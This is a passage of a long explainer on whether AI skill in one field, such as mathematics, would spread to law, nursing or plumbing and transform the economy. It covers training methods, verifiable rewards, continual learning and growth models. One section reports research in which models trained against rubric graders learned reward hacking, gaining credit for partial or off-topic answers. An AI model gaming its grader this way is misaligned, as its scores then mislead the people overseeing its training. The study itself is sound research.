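# Would human-level AI in one field spread quickly to others? The skeptical case against near-term transformative AI

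## The claim, the terms and where AI stands

Informed estimates differ by decades on how soon AI systems that matched the best people in mathematics or programming would do the same in law, management, nursing or plumbing. Some researchers and company heads expect AI to outdo people at almost everything within a year or two. Skeptics accept much of what AI has already done but doubt that skill in one field spreads quickly to the rest, or that the economy would change quickly even if it did.

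The argument is about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The definition goes back to Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Later writers have made it more exact, but in different ways. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, use economic growth as the test in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). They note that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded three percent a year, a pace that doubles incomes in about 23 years. Transformative AI would have to push growth above that rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, define it as AI that can do nearly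 all valuable tasks at human cost or less. AI would meet this definition as soon as such a system existed but would meet the growth test only after firms had put it to work, so two people who agree about the technology can still predict very different dates.

Some skeptics use "transformative" more loosely. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions, as electricity did. They use the word without conceding that a new industrial revolution is only a few years away.

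The term *human-level* means little without a specified field and task. A model can do very well on the bar exam and still be no use in a law office. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* (2025) repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". The term is useful when it means doing all the work of a field as well as skilled people do it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test based on an employer's choice. It defines a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human team in the world with no AI. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work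 jobs. A system could pass both tests and still be unable to do physical work such as fitting a boiler.

### How a model gets its skills

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that the model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and has to supply it. After "the tenant must give thirty days' written", a well-trained model will rate "notice" as very likely. The text includes court rulings, nursing manuals and plumbers' forums, so pretraining alone gives a model some knowledge of nearly every trade that people write about.

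In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model then imitates worked examples, such as lawyers' answers to clients' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, it makes its own attempts at a task, and the training process rewards those that score well. A developer might have it try to fix the same software bug a thousand times, run the tests, and reinforce the attempts that passed. This works most easily on a *verifiable task*, one whose result a computer can check quickly and automatically. Writing a formal proof is an example. Deciding whether to merge two departments is not, because it may take three years to see whether the decision was right, and people will still disagree about it then.

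AI progress in one field could spread to another in two ways. In *skill transfer*, a model trained in one field also improves in another that it wasn't trained on. For example, a model trained on mathematical proofs might then write better legal analysis. In *method transfer*, the training method that worked in one field also works in another. If training on proofs didn't improve the model's legal analysis, a company could buy case files, write thousands of legal tasks, pay attorneys to draw up marking schemes, and improve the model with the same kind of reinforcement learning it used for proofs.

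The difference matters for timing. Skill transfer costs nothing extra and arrives on the same day as the mathematics model. With method transfer, someone has to pay for each field separately, and someone has to be able to score the work. If a model is good at both mathematics and law, outsiders can't tell which kind of transfer happened unless the developer publishes what went into the training. Most of the skeptical case is about skill transfer. It is harder to doubt that the method can work in other fields, and the disagreement about method transfer is over how many fields it suits and how long each one takes.

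People can also use the same model as a *chatbot* or as an *agent*. A chatbot answers in conversation, and a person supplies the context, checks the answer and acts on it. For example, a lawyer pastes in a lease clause, asks whether it allows subletting, reads the reply and writes to the client. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code runner. The lawyer gives an agent a folder of forty leases, and it extracts the subletting terms from each, drafts the letters and flags any leases it cannot resolve.

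### The chain from one skill to a changed economy

For AI to transform the economy soon, five things have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. **Skill in one field.** A model proves theorems or writes software as well as the best people.
2. **Skill in many fields.** Models reach that level in law, management, nursing and the rest, by either kind of transfer.
3. **Usable products.** Somebody turns the skill into a thing that a hospital or a law firm can rely on every day.
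4. **Adoption.** Hospitals and firms buy it, get permission to use it, and reorganize around it.
5. **Higher output.** The whole economy produces much more, including the parts that AI did not speed up directly.

The later links resemble the stages in Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. He takes these stages from the study of how innovations spread. His example starts with language models, then moves to a product (an AI code editor), to early adopters making simple apps for themselves, and finally to people adapting their habits to highly personalized software.

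Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned a longer chain of this kind into a forecast by multiplying the probabilities of the necessary steps. If the first link is granted, and each of the other four has a 70 percent chance of holding by some date provided the ones before it have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The proviso matters because one cause can strengthen several links together. Alexander, for example, raises the possibility of an AI so capable that it organizes its own spread through the economy. Judging each link in isolation and then multiplying would therefore give too low a number. Ramani and Wang, writing in The Gradient, think the dependence runs the other way and the hurdles are stronger in combination, because the economy needs AI to clear all the essential ones.

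### Who doubts what

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe AI skeptics as an eclectic group who share little beyond their disbelief. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI will soon set off a runaway acceleration of AI research, and his median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), which predates the current systems, the economist Robin Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive in a jump without much warning. Ramani and Wang find obstacles at every link after the first.

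On the other side, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put "powerful AI" one or two years away in a 2026 essay, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, says in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Halstead, expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

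The skeptics' most basic doubt is whether human-level AI in one field would spread quickly to others. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Ramani and Wang add that a lot of expertise is tacit and was never written down, so models haven't been trained on it. In 2023 they could also point to robotics, which lagged far behind language models. That point has weakened somewhat, since even Erdil expects AI in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, though plumbing is considerably harder than folding laundry.

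Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, think the field took a wrong turn with them and needs a different approach to reach AGI. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the wait could still be short. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The transformer, the design behind language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally large advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. The rule is crude, and an equally large advance might not be the one AGI needs. Still, a skeptic who says AI needs a new idea also has to argue that the idea is far off.

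The complaint about chatbots concerns the step from skill to usable product. If a person has to supply the context and check the result for every answer, the work can go no faster than that person. Agents loosen this limit but have their own problems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He says models lack basic learning abilities. The main one is *continual learning*, the lasting improvement an employee gains from experience on the job. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares benchmark results with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks suggest. He had little data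 from Anthropic, so the comparison leaves out a leading developer.

A person can doubt that AI will be adopted quickly without doubting the technology itself. *Deployment lag* is the time between when a system can do a job and when it is used for that job. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of a technology through firms and households, including the changes they make to use it well. Ramani and Wang cite the London Underground, which still pays train drivers close to twice the national median wage even though technology that could replace them, wholly or partly, has existed for decades. Alexander, who is not skeptical of AI's abilities, measures the lag from the point where AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to the point where it does half of them. He gives even odds that this will take less than ten years.

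In economic production, a *weak link* is a task that is hard to speed up and that the rest of production depends on. In Ramani and Wang's example, AI makes writing much faster but does not speed up construction. People who want houses do not get them sooner, and construction's share of total spending rises.

Those who expect rapid change mostly think it will start with AI research, rather than proceed one occupation at a time. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks their view into separate claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, the resulting loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will remake the world soon after it arrives. The loop is called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If it works,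 AI research matters more than any other field, because progress there would supply the skills AI lacks elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects today's limitations, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear as research accelerates. He and Erdil disagree, but less than the labels suggest. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such a takeoff within about three years above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 percent.

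A skeptic of one link can accept the others. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They found this strange, and warned new converts in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which never depended on models falling short. Williams, who sympathizes with the skeptics, thinks their best arguments dispute the speed and scale of what is coming, not its direction.

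### AI in December 2026

The first link now holds. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. According to Williams, time horizons on certain software tasks have doubled every three to four months since 2024. In November Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, a round-up in Don't Worry About the Vase. By early December, according to *AI #197*, US security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and eight large technology companies had joined the government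 in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Progress elsewhere is less even. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz judged AIs still "remarkably bad" at writing.

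## Why skill in one field might not carry over to others

A mathematician who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly write a readable essay too. AI has now proved it but still writes poor essays. Skeptics attribute gaps like this to the way models learn, and they expect the gaps to last until someone finds a different way to train them.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

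François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separated being good at something from being good at learning things. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks. The efficiency depends on the system's *priors* (what it had built in at the start), its *experience* (the practice it needed) and the *generalization difficulty* of the tasks (how far they depart from what it practiced). For a fixed level of skill, and leaving out some weights, the measure comes to:

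*average over tasks of: generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

Suppose two students reach the same chess rating, one after 500 games and the other after 50,000. They are equally skilled at chess, but the student who needed 500 games scores far higher on Chollet's measure and would probably do better if both now took up law.

Chollet used chess to explain why skill in a machine is weaker evidence of general ability than the same skill in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with a general ability that could have been used to learn something else. A chess program may owe its strength to its programmers, or to practice on a scale that no person could match. Chollet wrote that with unlimited training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it any better at learning. If that is right, we can learn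 a lot from the Riemann proof about AI in mathematics but very little about AI in nursing.

Models need a lot of practice. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of *tokens*, the word fragments they work with. That is at least 50,000 times as much, and perhaps close to a million times.

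Amodei thinks the comparison with human learning is partly unfair. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, he says a model starts from random numbers while a human brain starts with a great deal that evolution supplied, so pretraining falls somewhere between a person's learning and evolution. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have handed down anything like a trained model. Evolution's head start also wouldn't explain why a pretrained model still needs something like a hundred professors to pick up another programming language, when an educated person doesn't.

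Larger models learn more from the same data, but size alone will not close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, an equation that DeepMind researchers fitted to many training runs, gives a model's prediction error as

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of data, and *E* is error that no model can remove. A bigger model shrinks only the middle term. In an efficiently trained model the middle and last terms are of similar size, so an infinitely large model could let the last term roughly double and still predict equally well. With β at about 0.28, doubling that term means using about 12 times less data. Patel puts the saving at about ten. People would still be thousands of times more efficient.

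But a skill learned from purchased training data is still useful. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet in dialogue form, includes the doubt that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, and an employer has even less reason to care how a model became competent. A company trains a model once and then spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel accepts this, and reports that each skill takes hundreds of experts writing examples and marking schemes, and that the firms supplying this material earn billions of dollars a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also puts the yearly wages of knowledge workers in the tens of trillions. Spending on training data is small next to those wages, so inefficient learning is no great obstacle for common office tasks, though it matters much more where the data does not exist.

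### Rewards that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, too, practice is available in some fields and not in others. Proving theorems, like fixing software bugs, suits this kind of training because attempts are easy to repeat and check. A model can make a thousand attempts at one theorem, and a proof checker marks each one right or wrong within seconds and at almost no cost. As the model improves, the developer can give it harder theorems.

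For code, unit tests serve as the checker. They run the program on set inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Some attempts have to succeed, or there is nothing to reinforce, which is one reason companies pay experts for worked examples beforehand. All thousand attempts also start from the same place, so whatever the successful ones did differently is probably what worked.

A model might make 1,000 proposals for a chain of bakeries, one of which is to expand into airports. To test that idea, people have to sign leases and bake bread. The test gives a single result a couple of years later, which also depends on rents, flour prices and competitors' actions. Nobody can then return the chain to its original state to test the other 999 proposals.

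Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a training task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can run it over and over from an identical start. His example is using a website. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet AI improved at using websites much more slowly than at coding. He thinks one cause is that Amazon will block anyone who sends a thousand bots through its checkout. Developers can build copies of popular sites for AI to practice on, and coding agents should make those copies cheaper. But nobody can build a copy of a jury or an electorate that is accurate enough for AI to learn from in the same way.

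Parts of mathematics have this problem too. In Patel's interview *Grant Sanderson*, Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, recounts the history of fifth-degree equations. Lagrange suggested studying them through their symmetries. About fifty years later, Abel proved that no general formula solves them, and Galois developed the idea of symmetry into what became group theory. The academy in Paris rejected Galois's papers, so a training run that relied on the academy's grades would have given his work no reward. Mathematicians took most of a century to agree on the idea's value, and its uses in physics and cryptography came even later.

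#### Rubrics and checkable parts

Developers are also trying to train models on work that a computer can't check automatically. A common method is to use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second model uses to grade each answer. For a legal memo, an expert might write "states the filing deadline" and "deals with the main contrary precedent", and the model being trained would be rewarded for each criterion the grader marks as met. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes one of many such schemes, in which the grader compares answers in pairs using criteria adapted to the question. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers who used automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones got better results than with either alone.

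A model can also learn to raise its grader's score without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one grader, then had three leading models from different families judge the answers. With a weak grader, the training score rose a great deal without a matching improvement in the judges' scores, and the exploitation grew as training went on. The models got credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for material that was roughly on topic. A stronger grader greatly reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

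The rubrics caused a separate problem. Even with strong graders, judges working without a rubric sometimes rated the answers as worse overall after training. The answers covered more points but were less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded. One would expect this from rewarding a list, because it is much easier to write "mentions the side effects" than to write down what makes advice sound. The judges were also models, so doctors might have rated the answers differently. The experiment suggests that rubrics extend reinforcement learning into fields without right answers, but that the quality of the grading limits how far the training can go.

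Better graders are possible. Patel describes how DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary language, which formal checkers can't verify, and trained a second model to check the first one's work. This worked for mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong even when it is written in ordinary language.

Developers can also break an uncheckable job into pieces, some of which are checkable. A court case, for example, includes citations, deadlines, and damages calculations that can be checked. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thinks more things are checkable than people suppose, once one counts the necessary parts of a task and the ways they combine. He also agrees with Amodei that training on checkable tasks often helps with other tasks, though less. This approach probably does work for software engineering, because so much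 of it comes in testable pieces. But in a trial, somebody still has to decide which argument the judge will believe, and checking the citations doesn't settle that.

### Learning on the job

Much of what a good employee knows was never in any training course. Patel (2025) made this his main objection in his June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and they didn't improve with use. When he rewrote a bad paragraph for a model and told it what was wrong, its next suggestions were better, but it had lost everything it had learned by the next session.

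Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. However good the notes become, nobody will learn to play from them. Coding agents already keep notes like these by summarizing long sessions, and Patel found that they sometimes undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

In December 2025 Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. If models were about to learn such things on the job, he argued, this was a waste of money, and if they weren't, AGI was not close. He tells of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that.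 Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody will build a separate training program for each small task, down to how one laboratory prepares its slides, and people are useful because they don't need one. A week earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made the broader complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The argument from spending is weaker than it looks. Patel concedes that teaching a model a common tool such as Excel once can be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that OpenAI might hire Wall Street staff to write training data simply because banks pay well for a specialized product. Another suggested that training on a wide enough variety of tasks could itself teach a model how to learn.

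Amodei replies with the same argument and cites a precedent. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sweep of the web, began to generalize. He sees reinforcement learning following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. The precedent is real, but the web already existed and cost almost nothing to collect, while somebody has to build each new task for reinforcement learning. Researchers can measure how far skills spread from such training, and Patel calls it an open question.

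Amodei also doubts that a model has to change permanently to learn. A model can adapt a lot within a session if its *context*, the material it can take into account at once, holds a million tokens. An employee who takes in 2,000 words an hour for eight hours a day will get through about two million words in six months. That is only a few times what such a context holds, so a new hire's first six months may soon fit. But models tend to get worse as their context fills up. Amodei partly blamed training on shorter contexts than users later need, and Patel took this as a hint that skill on short tasks doesn't automatically become skill on long ones. Whatever the model learns also has to reach its permanent memory somehow, or every copy will start from scratch.

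Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied under the June essay that the difference between people and models is one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, he said, but they are improving at both. He thought a little extra training would have fixed the problems with the podcast tasks, and that on most useful work models failed for other reasons, such as getting confused. He expected AI to automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people.

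The most ambitious reply is recursive self-improvement, in which AI itself finds the missing learning method. Optimists expect the new method to then master other fields from mostly synthetic data and a little contact with the real world, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Christiano goes further in the interview with Patel. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, and thinks people might be unable to compete even with a system trained entirely inside a data center. In 2025 Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had stumped people for decades. He has since largely come to agree with the optimists.

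In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs and named continual learning as a likely one, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. In late November, Patel was still calling GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, saying it could solve famous mathematical problems but couldn't be his video editor.

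### Moravec's paradox and robots

Editing video seems easier than proving a great theorem only because we are judging by what people find hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was far easier to make a computer match an adult at checkers than to make it match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement in animals, so these feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work. Ranking jobs by how hard people find them is therefore a poor guide to the order in which machines will learn them.

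Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that people keep naming a feat that will change everything, such as winning at chess or solving hard mathematics, but when AI achieves it, much less changes than they expected. He can imagine AI becoming superb at whatever people turn into a test while still failing outside those tests, but he thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization in practice.

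Robots offer a direct test of Moravec's observation. According to Patel, a person can learn within hours to do useful work with a remote-controlled robot arm. The hardware is evidently good enough, so what's missing is a system that learns to control it. Although companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, robots still can't do complex, open-ended physical work. Developers have had to gather data in many homes to teach them to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

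A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the 16 years of seeing and moving that came before, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Yet Waymo's cars do carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Driving is the sort of skill Moravec had in mind, and Waymo achieved it by using huge amounts of data, as Chollet described. Erdil's forecast of laundry-folding robots by 2027 would be another example, if it comes true. Moravec's paradox is therefore still a fairly good guide to which skills will arrive late and require the most data, but it gives no reason to think that any of them will stay out of reach. Plumbers' jobs are safe for longer than paralegals' mainly because there is no collection of pipe repairs to train on that compares to the text on the internet.

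### A few insights or a great deal of content

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about the underlying question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence might rest on a small number of deep insights, so a single project that found them could build a system that improved itself and soon outdid everyone at nearly everything. Hanson thought that ability consists mostly of a vast stock of particular facts, tools and tricks, which many groups build up and trade with one another. A system that masters mathematics may already have most of what it needs for law if Yudkowsky is right, but it has mostly just learned mathematics if Hanson is.

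In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from unusually little play, as strong evidence against Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. A single algorithm had apparently suddenly made learning much more efficient. The gain did not obviously carry over to language models, since Patel doubts that their training efficiency has improved much in recent years.

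Other general methods did carry over. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation, then found that it could also generate text and images. They developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programs, and now use them across many fields. Both examples support Yudkowsky, but Hanson can point to the hundreds of experts that each new skill seems to require. A study that Patel ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, partly supports both views. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, which takes no expertise in law or medicine.

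AI progress so far seems to have come from applying a few general methods to a huge amount of content. The same methods are therefore fairly likely to work in other fields where such content exists, but there is much less reason to expect skill in one field to carry over to another without it.

### What would count against each argument

Chollet's argument would be much weaker if a model, with no further training, became good at an unfamiliar task after about as much practice as a person needs. Patel suggests testing this with a video game the model has never seen. Chollet built ARC, a set of puzzles, for the same purpose.

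The argument about checkable rewards implies that training only on proofs and code will barely improve a model's business advice. Experienced managers could test this by comparing advice from before and after such training without knowing which was which. It would count heavily against the skeptics if the managers found a large improvement, or if gains from rubric training held up in the same kind of blind comparison.

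To test continual learning, the reader who defended varied training proposed checking whether models trained on more kinds of tasks learn a new one faster after release. An office could run a simpler test by comparing an AI that had worked there for six months with a fresh copy of the same model. If the experienced copy were better by as much as an experienced employee is better than a new one, that would answer Patel's objection. A robot that could do repairs in an unfamiliar house after a few hours of instruction would be strong evidence against Moravec's paradox, but not if it first needed data from thousands of houses. The strongest evidence against Hanson's position would be a single change to a learning algorithm that raised ability in many fields at once, without new data from any of them.

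Before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Sanderson suggested that the kind of proof an AI found would indicate how far its skill might carry over to other work. If the proof connected two existing fields, he would not expect it to be much evidence about office work, since a video editor's job isn't to connect distant fields. If it required a large new body of theory, he would be surprised if an AI capable of that did not affect the rest of the economy. The hypothesis has since been proved, so mathematicians can work out which kind of proof it is.

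## Why economic theory expects the weakest tasks to set the pace

Suppose AI's skill does spread, and within a few years models can do most of what lawyers, managers and programmers do. Weak links such as construction could still keep the economy from growing much faster.

Ramani and Wang suggest in The Gradient that making writing 100 times faster might only double total output if construction does not speed up. They apply the same reasoning to research. If a discovery requires both summarizing papers and pipetting fluids, a laboratory that automates the summaries still has to wait for the pipetting. They also quote the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project in which nobody can go home until every student has finished.

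How much this matters depends on how badly the plentiful tasks replace the scarce ones, and that is hard to judge from examples.

### A model of many tasks

Economists usually write the argument as an equation in which total output *Y* depends on the amount *Yᵢ* of each task that gets done. In its simplest form, with all tasks equally important, it is

*Y = (average over tasks of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

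The number σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the scarcest one determines output. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks becomes unlimited. If σ is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited, which is hard to believe of any real economy.

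Now let AI do tasks that make up half of all costs, for nothing and in any quantity. Suppose the people who used to do them move to the other half and are just as good at it. Output then rises by a factor of

*(1/0.5)^(1/(1−σ))*

This factor combines two gains. Twice as many people now work on the remaining tasks, which doubles output. The abundant free work also partly substitutes for work that is still scarce, which multiplies output again by (1/0.5)^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0, the free work adds nothing, so output only doubles. When σ is 0.5, it doubles output again, so output quadruples. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

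If the displaced workers cannot move, the economy gains only from the extra writing. Output then does not change if σ is 0, and doubles if σ is 0.5. Ramani and Wang's doubling fits the case where σ is 0 and workers do move, provided that writing and construction each initially made up half of costs.

The result changes enormously if AI makes 95 percent of costs free instead of half:

| How much output multiplies | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
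|---|---|---|---|
| Half of costs free, workers stay put | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Half of costs free, workers move | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 95% of costs free, workers stay put | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 95% of costs free, workers move | 20 | 72 | 400 |

If AI does for free the tasks that make up 95 percent of costs, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets twenty times as many workers. Output can then rise twentyfold, even if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If AI does half the work, the same equation allows only a doubling, which supports the skeptics. For the skeptics to be right, the tasks that resist automation have to make up a sizable part of costs, or the people AI displaces have to be unable to do them.

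How long a gain takes matters as much as its size. A fourfold rise over 70 years is growth of 2 percent a year, which is ordinary. A 400-fold rise over 20 years would be growth of about 35 percent a year.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

σ hardly matters for small improvements. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the size of the gain times the activity's share of the economy. If office cleaning makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent more productive, total output rises 0.2 percent.

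The best-known low estimate of AI's effect uses this rule. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving there, a little over 14 percent. This gives a productivity rise of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He thought even this might be too high, because the evidence on savings came from tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

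Agents have made the inputs to that multiplication largely outdated. The cost savings came from experiments in which a chatbot helped people write documents or answer customers. An agent that finishes a programmer's day of work on its own saves far more than a seventh of the cost. The 4.6 percent is out of date too. Acemoglu took the roughly 20 percent of tasks that researchers had judged open to AI in the days of GPT-4 and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of them, a proportion taken from a study of computer vision.

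If AI instead halved the cost of tasks worth 20 percent of output, the same calculation would give a gain of 10 percent over a decade, or about one percentage point a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result shows how much the estimate depends on them. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Aghion and Bunel reworked the calculation in 2024 with different assumptions and got 0.7 points a year. Gains of this size would matter a great deal to a finance ministry but would still be far from an industrial revolution.

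Hulten's rule becomes unreliable when the changes are large. If AI made half the economy ten times as productive, applying the rule with the original shares would give a 3.2-fold rise in output. In the many-task model with mobile workers, output would rise 2.3-fold with σ at 0.5 and only 1.8-fold with σ at 0, because the improved half becomes a smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, analyzed what the rule omits, including how easily firms can substitute one input for another. Allowing for this nearly tripled their estimate of the damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output. Oil was a small part of the economy, but little could replace it at short notice. They also found that the growing weight of slow-improving sectors reduced cumulative US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by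 20 percentage points.

### Baumol's cost disease

Economists call this growing weight *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. He and William Bowen gave the example of a Schubert string quartet, which takes four players as long to perform now as it did in Schubert's day. Factory workers produce more each year and earn more, and musicians' pay has to keep up or they will find other jobs. A concert therefore keeps getting more expensive relative to a television. Ramani and Wang cite Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who explain the rising relative prices of healthcare and education in the same way.

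Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's idea to automation. They suggested that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation without reaching it. Growth is still steady in the long run rather than taking off, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income, because the few tasks that only people can do become so expensive compared with everything else.

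If machines took over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and σ were 0.5, long-run growth in this model would be about 2 percent a year, close to the long-standing US rate. Automation could therefore continue for a century without visibly changing the growth rate.

The steady pace of automation is an assumption, and Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough to specify how fast it proceeds. If 10 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year, the same formula would give growth of 20 percent, provided investment in machines could keep up. Cost disease can keep growth ordinary even when nearly all tasks are automated, but only if automation arrives slowly.

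### How slowly an explosion could begin

To estimate the pace, Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti examined how much of US growth since 1950 came from automation, then projected the same process forward.

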